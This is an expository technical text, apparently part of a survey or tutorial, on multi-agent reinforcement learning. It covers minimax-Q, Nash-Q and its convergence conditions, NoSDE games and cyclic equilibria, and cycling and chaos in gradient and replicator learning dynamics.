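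The table gives the share of decided games that each policy won. The last column is calculated from that share and the number of decided games.

| Training | Won against random | Won against hand-built | Won against own challenger | Decided games against challenger | Wins minus losses against challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random opponent | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% | 4,300 | about −1,300 |
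| Minimax-Q, self-play | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% | 4,400 | −1,100 |
| Q-learning, random opponent | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 5,500 | −5,500 |
| Q-learning, self-play | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% | 1,200 | −1,200 |

Q-learning in self-play had the best results against both ready-made opponents, yet it never scored against its challenger. Littman attributes this to Q-learning's search for deterministic policies, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. A defender that can predict the attacker's next step can stand there and take the ball. In one position he describes, the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south. The 76.3% against the hand-built player was luck, because the learner had found a defence that completely stopped that particular opponent.

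The winning percentages exaggerate how much safer minimax-Q was in self-play. To imitate discounting, Littman gave each of the 100,000 test steps a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw, which produced about 10,000 draws per test. The self-play Q-learner lost 1,200 games to its challenger and drew most of the rest. The self-play minimax-Q policy won 1,650 and lost 2,750, a net loss of 1,100. Exploitability measures lost reward, so these challengers exploited the two policies about equally. Q-learning trained against a random opponent did far worse than either. A better challenger might have found larger weaknesses in any of the four policies.

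A fully converged minimax-Q policy would at least break even, so the deficit of 1,100 shows that learning was unfinished. The game has 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 arrangements of players and ball, with 25 joint actions in each, which makes 19,000 Q-values. One million steps provide about 53 updates per Q-value on average, and far fewer for rare situations. Littman reduced the step size by a constant factor at every step, from 1 to 0.01 over the run. If this schedule continued forever, the step sizes would have a finite sum, so the later theorem would not apply. A longer run with suitable step sizes would bring minimax-Q to a safe policy, but no amount of training would prevent an opponent from blocking a deterministic attack.

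### What the guarantee costs

Minimax-Q is not an independent learner, because the agent has to see the opponent's action at every step and know that the game is zero-sum. In Littman's soccer game, its table has five times as many entries as an independent Q-learner's. It also solves a linear program at every step, which came to a million programs in each of Littman's runs. He suggested using approximate solutions, since each program differs only slightly from the last one for the same state.

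The requirement that every joint action keep occurring is harder to meet, because the agent controls only its own action. Suppose a minimax-Q agent plays ordinary matching pennies with $\gamma=0$ against an opponent that always shows heads. The agent learns that, against heads, heads earns 1 and tails earns −1. Its two entries for an opponent showing tails stay at their starting value of 1, so the linear program's solution is to always show heads, with a supposed guarantee of 1. An opponent that switches to tails will then win every round.

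In his retrospective, Littman acknowledges this weakness and prefers the guarantees of a later algorithm, R-Max. R-Max builds a model of the game and assumes the maximum reward in situations it has not explored enough, which draws the agent towards them. It plays near-optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps. The original convergence theorem for minimax-Q gives no time limit. *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) claims to be the first to bound the algorithm's error after a finite number of steps. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) still calls the question largely underexplored. That paper develops a neural-network version, but its theoretical analysis covers only the simpler case of linear approximation.

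Even after it converges, minimax-Q doesn't exploit weak opponents. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, proposed two criteria for a learning algorithm. It is rational if it converges to a best response whenever the other agents settle on fixed policies, and convergent if its own policy settles. Minimax-Q is convergent but not rational, while Q-learning is rational but not convergent. In matching pennies against a machine that shows heads 70% of the time, a converged minimax-Q agent still plays heads and tails equally often and earns nothing on average, while a Q-learner earns 0.4 per round. In Littman's soccer tests, the minimax-Q and Q-learning policies trained against a random player both beat that player in over 99% of decided games, but in 100,000 steps the Q-learner finished 11,300 games and the minimax-Q agent only 6,500.

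Some critics questioned whether an agent that keeps learning needs a safe mixed policy, since it can change a habit when an opponent starts to exploit it. Littman had replied in 1994 that a devious opponent could teach such an agent a poor policy and then exploit it. In the retrospective, he accepts that the sharp separation between training and testing was artificial, but maintains that it is reasonable to want a policy that plays well after learning has stopped.

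## Nash-Q and the limits of Q-values in general-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the most an agent can guarantee itself is also what it receives in every equilibrium, so minimax-Q can use this single number as the value of the next state. General-sum games have no such number, because one stage game can have several equilibria that give an agent different payoffs. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) gives this as one reason why Shapley's procedure for computing equilibrium values has no general-sum counterpart. Nash-Q, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman proposed in 1998, keeps the structure of minimax-Q but replaces the value of the matrix game with the agents' payoffs in a Nash equilibrium.

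### The Nash-Q update

To find an equilibrium of a stage game, an agent needs everyone's payoffs. A Nash-Q agent therefore keeps a Q-table for each agent in the game, including itself, and observes every agent's action and reward. When joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, it changes one entry in each table $j$:

$$Q_j(s,\mathbf a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s,\mathbf a)+\alpha\left[r_j+\gamma\,\mathrm{Nash}_j\big(Q_1(s'),\dots,Q_n(s')\big)\right].$$

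Here $\mathrm{Nash}_j$ is agent $j$'s payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game at $s'$. If that stage game is the prisoner's dilemma, each agent's update uses the payoff for mutual defection, which is 1. The update reduces to ordinary Q-learning with a single agent and to minimax-Q in a two-agent zero-sum game.

The extra tables take up memory. With seven agents and six actions each, every agent stores about 1.96 million numbers per state, seven times as many as a joint-action learner. The equilibrium is also harder to find than in minimax-Q. Bowling and Veloso note that Nash-Q needs a quadratic program instead of a linear one.

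### Why the update is not a contraction

The convergence proof for minimax-Q works because changing every payoff by at most $c$ changes the value of a matrix game by at most $c$. Nash payoffs don't have this property. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but the row player prefers a concert and the column player prefers a film:

| | Column chooses concert | Column chooses film |
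|---|---|---|
| Row chooses concert | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses film | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both (concert, concert) and (film, film) are equilibria. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player chooses its own favourite with probability 2/3 and earns 2/3 on average. To run Nash-Q, the agents need a rule for selecting one of the three. Suppose they select the equilibrium with the largest total payoff, and their current estimate of the row player's payoff at the concert is 2.001. They then select the concert, which has a total of 3.001 against 3 for the film, and the column player's value is 1. If the next update lowers the estimate to 1.999, the concert's total drops to 2.999 and they select the film instead. The column player's value then jumps to 2, and the row player's falls by about 1.

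Here, a change of 0.002 in the table changes the next one by 0.9, whereas a contraction with factor $\gamma=0.9$ would change it by at most 0.0018.

The agents may also select different equilibria. If the row player assumes they will both go to the concert and the column player assumes they will both go to the film, each records a value of 2 for itself. Those values add up to 4, although no outcome gives the players more than 3 in total, and if both act on their assumptions they receive nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such mismatched updates can make the algorithm diverge.

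The jump can occur even when the equilibrium is unique, so a better selection rule wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose only the row player has a choice. The first action gives the row player 1 and the column player 10. The second gives the row player 1.001 and the column player 0. The row player takes the second action, so the column player's value is 0. If the payoff of 1.001 drops to 0.999, the row player switches and the column player's value jumps to 10. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's payoffs are the agent's own with the sign reversed, so when an agent is nearly indifferent between two actions, switching barely changes the opponent's value.

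### Hu and Wellman's condition

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that Nash-Q converges if the stage games that arise during learning are of a restricted kind. Besides the usual requirements on exploration and step sizes, one of two conditions must hold:

- Every stage game met during learning has a global optimum, and the agents use their payoffs at that point in their updates. A global optimum is a joint strategy $\sigma$ that gives every agent its highest payoff in the game, so $Q_i(\sigma)\ge Q_i(\pi)$ for every agent $i$ and every joint strategy $\pi$.
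- Every stage game met during learning has a saddle point, and the agents use their payoffs at that point in their updates. A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium $\sigma$ in which no agent loses if the others deviate, so $Q_i(\pi_i,\sigma_{-i})\le Q_i(\sigma)\le Q_i(\sigma_i,\pi_{-i})$ for every agent $i$ and all alternative strategies $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{-i}$.

Either condition restores the contraction. At a global optimum, agent $i$'s payoff is the largest entry in its own matrix, which can't change by more than the largest change in any entry. At a saddle point, agent $i$'s strategy guarantees it at least its equilibrium payoff, because deviations by the others can't lower its payoff. The others' strategies limit it to that payoff, because it can't gain by deviating. Its payoff is therefore the minimax value of its own matrix, with all the other agents treated as a single opponent, and the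 argument for minimax-Q applies.

Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a saddle point, since a defecting agent gains if its partner switches to cooperation. The concert-and-film game has neither a global optimum nor a saddle point.

Agents can't mix the two conditions by using a global optimum at some updates and a saddle point at others. Some games have both, such as the stag hunt, in which two hunters can either hunt a stag together or catch hares alone:

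| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Row hunts hare | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, hunting the stag together is a global optimum, and hunting hares is a saddle point. If an agent switched from the first equilibrium to the second, its value would fall from 3 to 1 even though the payoffs stayed the same.

The proof of the 1998 version of the theorem relied on a faulty lemma, which stated that the update is a contraction. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a counterexample to the lemma and located the flaw in its proof. Bowling also stated stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds and examined how they narrow the class of games the theorem covers.

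### Why the condition is hard to check

The condition applies to every intermediate table, and these tables depend on what the agents happen to have tried so far. Suppose a game ends with one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents start with tables of zeros and use $\alpha=0.1$. After they have tried every joint action once except the one where row defects and column cooperates, the stage game is:

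| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0.5 |
| Row defects | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Unlike the true game, this one has no saddle point. Its only equilibrium is mutual defection, where the row player would lose 0.1 if the column player began to cooperate. It has no global optimum either, because the two players' highest payoffs are in different cells. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this run, even though the violation disappears once the estimates are close to the true payoffs.

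Bowling and Veloso call it impossible to predict whether the assumption will stay satisfied during learning. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, think a game is extremely unlikely to satisfy it at all, and add that natural examples are hard to find outside zero-sum and common-payoff games. In those two classes, one can check the assumption in advance. If all agents receive the same rewards and start with identical Q-tables, their tables stay identical, and the largest entry is always a global optimum. In a zero-sum game, if the two agents' Q-tables start as negatives of each other, they remain so, and every stage game has a saddle point.

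Researchers still use the condition because they lack a better one. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) assumes it in a convergence proof for agents that take advice from other policies. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) adopts it for games between large groups of agents and describes it as classical.

Even correct Q-values don't determine how agents should play if several equilibria are equally good. Bowling and Veloso explain that agents can't postpone the choice of equilibrium until after learning, because the equilibrium they select in one state determines that state's value, which changes the stage games in all the states that lead to it. The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of states.

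### Nash-Q in practice, and two variants

Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on a pair of two-player grid games whose stage games violated the condition. Learning converged consistently in the game with one equilibrium Q-function. It sometimes failed to converge in the game with three, where the agents had several equilibria to choose from, as in the concert-and-film game. Nash-Q can therefore converge when the condition is violated, but two small games are too few to tell how often it does.

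Pairs of Nash-Q agents were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than pairs of single-agent Q-learners. Both agents also did better when at least one of them used Nash-Q than when neither did.

In 2001 Littman recast Nash-Q's two conditions as two simpler algorithms, together called Friend-or-Foe-Q. A Friend-Q agent uses the largest entry of its own matrix at the next state, as though the others would help it. A Foe-Q agent uses the minimax value, as though they would work against it. Each agent needs only its own rewards and a single table. Both updates are contractions in every game, so the Q-values always converge, but the resulting policies may not suit the game. In the concert-and-film game, two Friend-Q agents each expect 2, go to different events and earn nothing. Two Foe-Q agents each choose their own favourite with probability 1/3 and earn 2/3 on average, less than either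 would get if both went to the other's favourite.

Greenwald and Hall's Correlated-Q replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium, in which a referee draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each agent its part, and no agent can gain by disobeying. If the referee tosses a fair coin to send both players to either the concert or the film, each player's average payoff is 1.5, more than twice that of the mixed Nash equilibrium. The agents still have to agree on one of many correlated equilibria, and Correlated-Q includes several rules for choosing one, such as maximizing the total payoff.

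Shoham and colleagues report that Correlated-Q converged to uncorrelated equilibria in a number of experiments, but that there was no proof of convergence. They also doubt that agents would have a suitable referee in practice.

### A two-state game that Q-values cannot solve

Nash-Q and its variants all assume that agents can work out what to do from correct Q-values. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) showed that this can fail in a game with only two states and two players. Player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 moves in state 2, so neither has to guess what the other is doing at the same moment. The mover can keep the turn or pass it to the other player, and the discount factor is $\gamma=3/4$.

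| State | Mover | Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 earns 3 for every step on which player 2 keeps the turn, and player 2 earns 3 whenever player 1 sends the turn over.

No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium, because the players' best responses form a cycle. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 does better by sending the turn over and collecting 3 on every later step, which is worth 9, than by keeping forever, which is worth 4. If player 1 always sends, player 2 does better by sending too, because the turn comes straight back with a reward of 3. If player 2 always sends, player 1 would earn nothing by sending, so it keeps. And if player 1 always keeps, player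 2 should keep as well.

These best responses are all strict, so a player will mix only if the other does too. Both players must therefore mix in any stationary equilibrium, so each must be indifferent between keeping and sending. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 send, and let $V_i(s)$ be player $i$'s value in state $s$.

For player 1, keeping must be worth as much as the state itself, so $V_1(1)=1+\tfrac34V_1(1)$, which gives $V_1(1)=4$. Sending must be worth the same, so $\tfrac34V_1(2)=4$ and $V_1(2)=16/3$. But $V_1(2)$ also depends on what player 2 does there. Player 1 gets $\tfrac34\cdot4=3$ if player 2 sends and $3+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{16}{3}=7$ if player 2 keeps, so

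$$3q+7(1-q)=\tfrac{16}{3},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=\tfrac{5}{12}.$$

For player 2, the same reasoning gives $V_2(2)=4$ and $V_2(1)=16/3$. In state 1, player 2 gets $3+\tfrac34\cdot4=6$ if player 1 sends and $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{16}{3}=4$ if player 1 keeps, so

$$6p+4(1-p)=\tfrac{16}{3},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The game therefore has exactly one stationary equilibrium. Its Q-values are:

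| State and action | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 4 | 4 |
| State 1, send | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, keep | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, send | 3 | 4 |

In each state, the mover's two actions have the same Q-value. Every mixture of them is therefore an equilibrium of the stage game, so the Q-values don't determine the probabilities 2/3 and 5/12. In a single-agent problem, a tie like this is harmless because every way of breaking it is optimal. Here, player 2 has no reason of its own to send with probability 5/12, which matters only because it keeps player 1 indifferent. If player 2 sent with probability 1/2, player 1 would do best to keep the turn forever.

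Computing policies from the Q-values in another way can't help, since a different game can have exactly the same Q-values. If we raise two of player 1's rewards by 0.25, it gets 0.25 for sending in state 1 and 3.25 when player 2 keeps in state 2. Player 1 is then indifferent when $V_1(2)=5$, so player 2 must send with probability 1/2. All eight Q-values stay the same. For instance, player 1's Q-value for sending is still 4, since $0.25+\tfrac34\cdot5=4$. An algorithm that computes policies from Q-values alone will produce the same policies in both games, so it must be wrong in at least one.

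Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type, which they call a NoSDE game (for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium"), has such a twin. They note that an algorithm that stored state values as well as Q-values might avoid the problem, but they knew of no such algorithm. In the original game, a player who knew that $V_1(2)=16/3$ could work out $q$ from player 1's Q-values of 3 and 7 in state 2.

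Friend-or-Foe-Q fails in the same game, although its Q-values converge. With Friend-Q, both players always send, and player 1 gets nothing from a position that has a value of 9 in its table. With Foe-Q, both always keep, and player 1 passes up the 9 it could get by sending.

### Cyclic equilibria

Equilibria are easier to compute in a game that ends after a fixed number of steps. The agents can solve the stage games at the last step, then use the resulting values to build and solve the stage games one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Kearns, Mansour and Singh prove in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* that this gives a Nash equilibrium in general-sum games, whatever rule the agents use to select among stage-game equilibria. The resulting policies may depend on how many steps remain. With an infinite horizon, the same calculation, called value iteration, gives a stationary equilibrium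 only if the values converge as the number of steps grows, and in general-sum games they may not.

In the two-state game, they don't. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that if all values start at zero, no rule for selecting stage-game equilibria makes them converge to those of the stationary equilibrium. They approach a cycle of length five instead. Value iteration works backward from the end, so the players follow its policies in reverse order:

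| Step in the cycle | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | send | keep |
| 2 | keep | keep |
| 3 | keep | keep |
| 4 | keep | send |
| 5 | send | send |

If both players follow this timetable, player 2 ends up holding the turn for three steps, earning 1 on each while player 1 earns 3. Player 2 then sends the turn to player 1, who sends it straight back, giving player 2 a reward of 3. Player 1 sends because it will then earn 3 on each of the next three steps, and player 2 sends because it expects to get the turn back at once. At each step of the cycle, the player holding the turn does strictly better by following the timetable than by taking the other action.

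Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. The players rotate through a fixed list of stationary policies, and neither can gain at any point by being the only one to deviate. Unlike in tit-for-tat, the rotation doesn't depend on what the other player does.

Both players also earn more in the long run than in the stationary equilibrium. Player 1 averages 1.8 per step instead of about 1.21, and player 2 averages 1.2 instead of about 1.13. The changing policies are the solution here, even though they could look like a failure of the algorithm. To use them, the players have to keep the whole list and follow a common clock. The last policy alone could be any of the five rows, none of which is an equilibrium by itself.

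Because the values are bounded, they must eventually come close to earlier values, which produces an approximate cycle. If the values $k$ iterations apart differ by at most $\varepsilon$, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma^k)$ by deviating from the resulting cycle. Zinkevich and colleagues leave open how many iterations it takes in general to reach an approximate cycle and how long the cycles are.

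Their experiments on random games suggest that short cycles are common. They generated games with integer rewards from 0 to 99 and deterministic transitions, and ran value iteration for 1,000 steps with $\gamma=0.75$. In turn-taking games with 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions, value iteration reached a cycle of length 100 or less in 99.99% of cases, counting a settled policy as a cycle of length one. It did not find a stationary equilibrium in a small share of these games. Of those, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one that value iteration failed to find.

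Games with simultaneous moves were harder. Zinkevich and colleagues tried eight rules for selecting stage-game solutions: Friend, Foe, a Nash rule and five correlated-equilibrium rules. In 26% of the games with 10 states and 3 actions per player, all eight failed to reach a stationary equilibrium. The rule that maximizes the total payoff reached a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99% of the time. The values failed to settle more often in larger games, because a cycle in any group of states is enough to keep them changing.

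These results concern value iteration with known rules, so they don't show that agents learning from noisy experience would find the same cycles or agree on where they are in a cycle. The cycles also differ from those that gradient and reinforcement learning rules can produce, in which the changing policies need not form an equilibrium.

Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, later used a different method to reach the stationary equilibrium of a NoSDE game. It runs a separate no-regret learner in each state and gives it the current Q-values as rewards. Each learner's policy depends on the whole history of those values, so two games with the same final Q-values can lead to different policies. In the full version of the paper, the current policies converged to the equilibrium under two of the no-regret rules they tested. They proved convergence for single-agent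 problems but not for Markov games in general.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of values behind Q-learning, has no general-sum counterpart. He bases this on the NoSDE result and on proofs that even weaker kinds of stationary equilibrium are hard to compute. Dynamic programming still works in special classes of games. For other games, he points to correlated equilibria whose policies change over time, which agents can reach by no-regret learning.

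### The case against equilibrium as the goal

Shoham and colleagues trace these difficulties to Nash-Q's use of Nash equilibrium, both in the update and as the standard for judging the result. They argue that neither use is well justified.

An agent has a reason to follow a maximin policy because it guarantees a minimum expected payoff whatever the opponent does. An equilibrium policy lacks this guarantee. In the concert-and-film game, going to the concert is part of an equilibrium, but the row player earns nothing by going if the column player goes to the film. Shoham and colleagues ask why agents should use learning to coordinate at all if they need an outside authority to tell them which equilibrium to play.

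They also question why equilibria of individual stage games should matter to agents that will play each other again. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma=0.9$, Nash-Q's saddle point is permanent defection, which is worth 10 to each agent. Two agents that both play tit-for-tat earn 30 each, and neither can gain by switching to another policy, so this is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Nash-Q can't find it because its policies depend only on the game's single state and not on past moves.

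Shoham and colleagues think the field had never settled which problem it was trying to solve, and they distinguish four:

- **Describing how people learn.** Researchers compare learning models with human behaviour in experiments.
- **Distributed control.** A designer gives several agents learning procedures that should lead them to a good joint policy. Equilibrium plays no role, because the agents can't abandon the procedures they were given.
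- **Equilibrium between learning algorithms.** Each agent's choice of learning algorithm should be a best response to the others' choices.
- **Designing one good agent.** The designer looks for the learning algorithm that earns the most against a specified class of other agents.

Shoham and colleagues prefer the last of these for artificial intelligence. Their example is the Trading Agent Competition, where research teams' programs traded in simulated markets. None of the programs computed a Nash equilibrium, even though game theory might seem useful there. Most concentrated on predicting prices and treated them as external events, much as an independent learner treats other agents. Shoham and colleagues concede that the programs might approach an equilibrium if teams kept improving them from one competition to the next, but doubt that modelling this process would give designers much useful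 insight.

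## Cycles and chaos when agents learn at the same time

In the two-state game of Zinkevich and colleagues, value iteration cycles even though the rules are known. Agents that adjust their policies in small steps can also cycle, including in zero-sum games. In the simplest example, two agents each control one number.

### Two agents and one product

Suppose the first agent chooses $x$ and tries to raise $f=xy$, while the second chooses $y$ and tries to lower it. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$, because if either number isn't zero, the other agent gains by moving. Both agents take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment. The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction, so

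$$x'=x+\eta y,\qquad y'=y-\eta x.$$

The cross terms cancel in the squared distance from the equilibrium:

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and doubles in about 139 steps. Agents that start at (1, 0) move to (1, −0.1) and then to (0.99, −0.2). They circle the equilibrium once every 63 steps and end each loop 37% further from it than they began.

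Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. With $\eta=0.01$, the distance from the origin doubles in about 13,900 steps. In the limit of infinitely small steps, $dx/dt=y$ and $dy/dt=-x$, so $x^2+y^2$ changes at the rate $2xy-2xy=0$ and the agents circle forever. Step sizes that satisfy the convergence conditions for Q-learning don't make the agents converge here either. If the $k$-th step has size $1/(k+1)$, the distance grows by only 36% in total, but the agents never stop circling because the step sizes have an infinite sum.

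A single agent doing gradient descent can't circle like this, because each small enough step lowers its objective, so it can't return to an earlier point. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, point out that when each agent follows the gradient of its own objective, the combined motion need not be the gradient of any single function. Learning can then cycle, settle at points where an agent could still gain by moving, or avoid some Nash equilibria almost surely.

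Matching pennies is the same example with limits on $x$ and $y$. If the row player shows heads with probability $p$ and the column player with probability $q$, the row player's average payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. Setting $x=2p-1$ and $y=2q-1$ turns this into $xy$, which the row player tries to raise and the column player tries to lower. The spiral stops growing when a policy reaches always heads or always tails. If the players cut off steps at these limits, each then swings between the two extremes on every loop. The row player's exploitability is $|x|$, so it keeps returning to its maximum of 1.

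### Replicator dynamics

Several reinforcement learning rules have the same small-step limit. Cross's rule from 1973 is the easiest to work out. When action $a$ earns a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, the agent raises its probability $\pi(a)$ by $\alpha r(1-\pi(a))$ and lowers every other probability $\pi(b)$ by $\alpha r\,\pi(b)$. Let $v(a)$ be the average reward of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy. The average change in $\pi(a)$ is then

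$$\alpha\Big[\pi(a)v(a)(1-\pi(a))-\sum_{b\ne a}\pi(b)v(b)\,\pi(a)\Big]=\alpha\,\pi(a)\Big[v(a)-\sum_b\pi(b)v(b)\Big].$$

As $\alpha$ shrinks, the noise averages out and the policy follows the replicator dynamics:

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt}=\pi(a)\Big[v(a)-\sum_b\pi(b)v(b)\Big].$$

Under the replicator equation, actions that earn more than the agent's current average become more likely. Biologists use the same equation to model the shares of competing types in a population.

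*An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026) links the replicator dynamics to two other learning rules in single-state games. Q-learning approximates the replicator dynamics if its steps are tiny and it picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their Q-values. The policy gradient method REINFORCE reduces to the same dynamics, once noise averages out, if the agent subtracts its average payoff from each reward.

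In matching pennies, the replicator dynamics are

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(1-x^2)\,y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-(1-y^2)\,x.$$

These are the circling equations with extra factors that slow each policy's change as it becomes more deterministic. The logarithm of $1-x^2$ changes at the rate $-2xy$ and that of $1-y^2$ at the rate $2xy$. These rates cancel, so $(1-x^2)(1-y^2)$ stays constant. If the row player starts at 90% heads and the column player at 50%, this product is 0.36. Both players then swing between 10% and 90% heads forever, and their exploitability keeps returning to 0.8.

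### Why play returns in zero-sum games

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) found a conserved quantity of this kind for a family of learning rules called follow the regularized leader. Agent $i$ keeps a running total $s_i$ of what each action would have earned. It plays the policy that maximizes its expected total minus a penalty $h_i$, which usually favours mixed policies. If $h_i$ is negative entropy, the result is the replicator dynamics.

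Suppose a two-agent zero-sum game has an equilibrium $\pi^*$ in which both agents use all their actions. In continuous time, the conserved quantity is

$$G=\sum_i\big[h_i^*(s_i)-\langle s_i,\pi_i^*\rangle\big],\qquad h_i^*(s_i)=\max_{\pi}\big\{\langle s_i,\pi\rangle-h_i(\pi)\big\},$$

where $\langle s_i,\pi\rangle$ is the expected total under $\pi$. For the replicator dynamics, $G$ equals, up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current policies from the equilibrium, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

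To see why $G$ stays constant, write $u_i$ for agent $i$'s average payoff. The rate of change of $G$ is

$$u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)-u_1(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)+u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)-u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2^*).$$

The first and third terms cancel because the game is zero-sum. An agent that mixes over all its actions in equilibrium must be indifferent between them, so each equilibrium policy earns the same amount against every opponent policy. The remaining two terms therefore equal the value of the game with opposite signs, so they cancel too.

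The totals $s_i$ change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's policy, so a set of starting points in the space of these totals keeps its volume as it moves. The constant $G$ keeps the differences between the totals bounded. Poincaré proved in 1890 that almost every path in such a system returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property known as recurrence. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares $G$ to the energy of a frictionless mechanical system.

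Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that recurrence also holds when the agents use different penalties, and in networks where every connected pair plays a zero-sum game. If some actions are used in no equilibrium, agents gradually drop them and may keep cycling among the rest. The agents converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is deterministic.

Each agent's average regret still falls to zero. With two actions and the entropy penalty, it is at most $0.69/t$ after time $t$. A plot of regret therefore doesn't show whether the agents have settled or will circle forever.

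### Why finite steps push play outward

An actual training run takes steps of finite size, and these usually raise $G$. Each update moves the totals along a straight line on which the slope of $G$ is initially zero. Because $G$ is convex, such a step can't lower it, just as a straight step along the tangent of a circle can't end inside the circle.

Multiplicative weights is the discrete counterpart of the replicator dynamics. The agent multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta v(a)}$ and rescales. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, each update multiplies the distance to it by about $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, as in the $xy$ example. Bailey and Piliouras proved in 2018 that in zero-sum games, multiplicative weights moves the policies towards the boundary, where some probabilities are near zero, even if the only equilibrium mixes over every action. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020)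 proves that in almost all zero-sum games the policies don't stay near the equilibrium, although one of its theorems doesn't cover ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

Recurrence is a borderline case because finite steps make the learners' strategies spiral outward instead of circling, while suitable regularization can make them spiral inward.

### Shapley's game, where the average fails too

In zero-sum games, an engineer can at least use the average of the policies. In 1964, Shapley gave a general-sum game in which even the average keeps moving under fictitious play. Under this rule, each agent plays a best response to the frequencies of the other's past actions. In the simplest version of the game, each player picks a number from 1 to 3. The row player gets a payoff of 1 for matching the column player's number, and the column player gets a payoff of 1 for picking the number after the row player's,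 with 1 following 3.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

From (1, 1), the column player eventually moves to 2, the row player follows, the column player moves to 3, and so on around six cells. An agent switches only after it has seen the opponent's new action often enough to outweigh the old record. That record keeps growing, so each stay is longer than the one before. The ratio between them approaches about 1.47, which makes each full cycle about ten times as long as the last. The most recent stay always makes up a large share of the history, so the average frequencies never settle.

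In the equilibrium, each agent plays its three actions equally often and earns 1/3 per round on average. In each round of the cycle, one of the agents earns 1, so failing to converge raises their combined payoff from 2/3 to 1.

### Chaos and reproducibility

A cycle is predictable once it has been observed for long enough, but chaotic learning is not. A process is chaotic if it stays within bounds while tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent. For two runs whose parameters start a tiny distance apart at $\theta_0$ and $\theta'_0$, it is

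$$\lambda=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac1h\log\frac{\|\theta_h-\theta'_h\|}{\|\theta_0-\theta'_0\|},$$

where $h$ counts updates. On a steady cycle $\lambda$ is zero, because a run that starts slightly ahead stays slightly ahead. The requirement of bounds also matters. The spiral in the $xy$ example has a positive exponent, but its path is perfectly predictable.

If $\lambda=0.01$ per update, a rounding difference of $10^{-7}$ grows to size 1 after about 1,600 updates. Making the arithmetic a thousand times more precise delays this by only about 690 updates. Two runs with the same code and random seed could end with different policies if their hardware rounds numbers differently. An exact copy of the computation would still reproduce the run, and long-run statistics may agree even when individual runs don't. For a chaotic process, the spread of results over many runs is more informative than the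 final policy of a single run.

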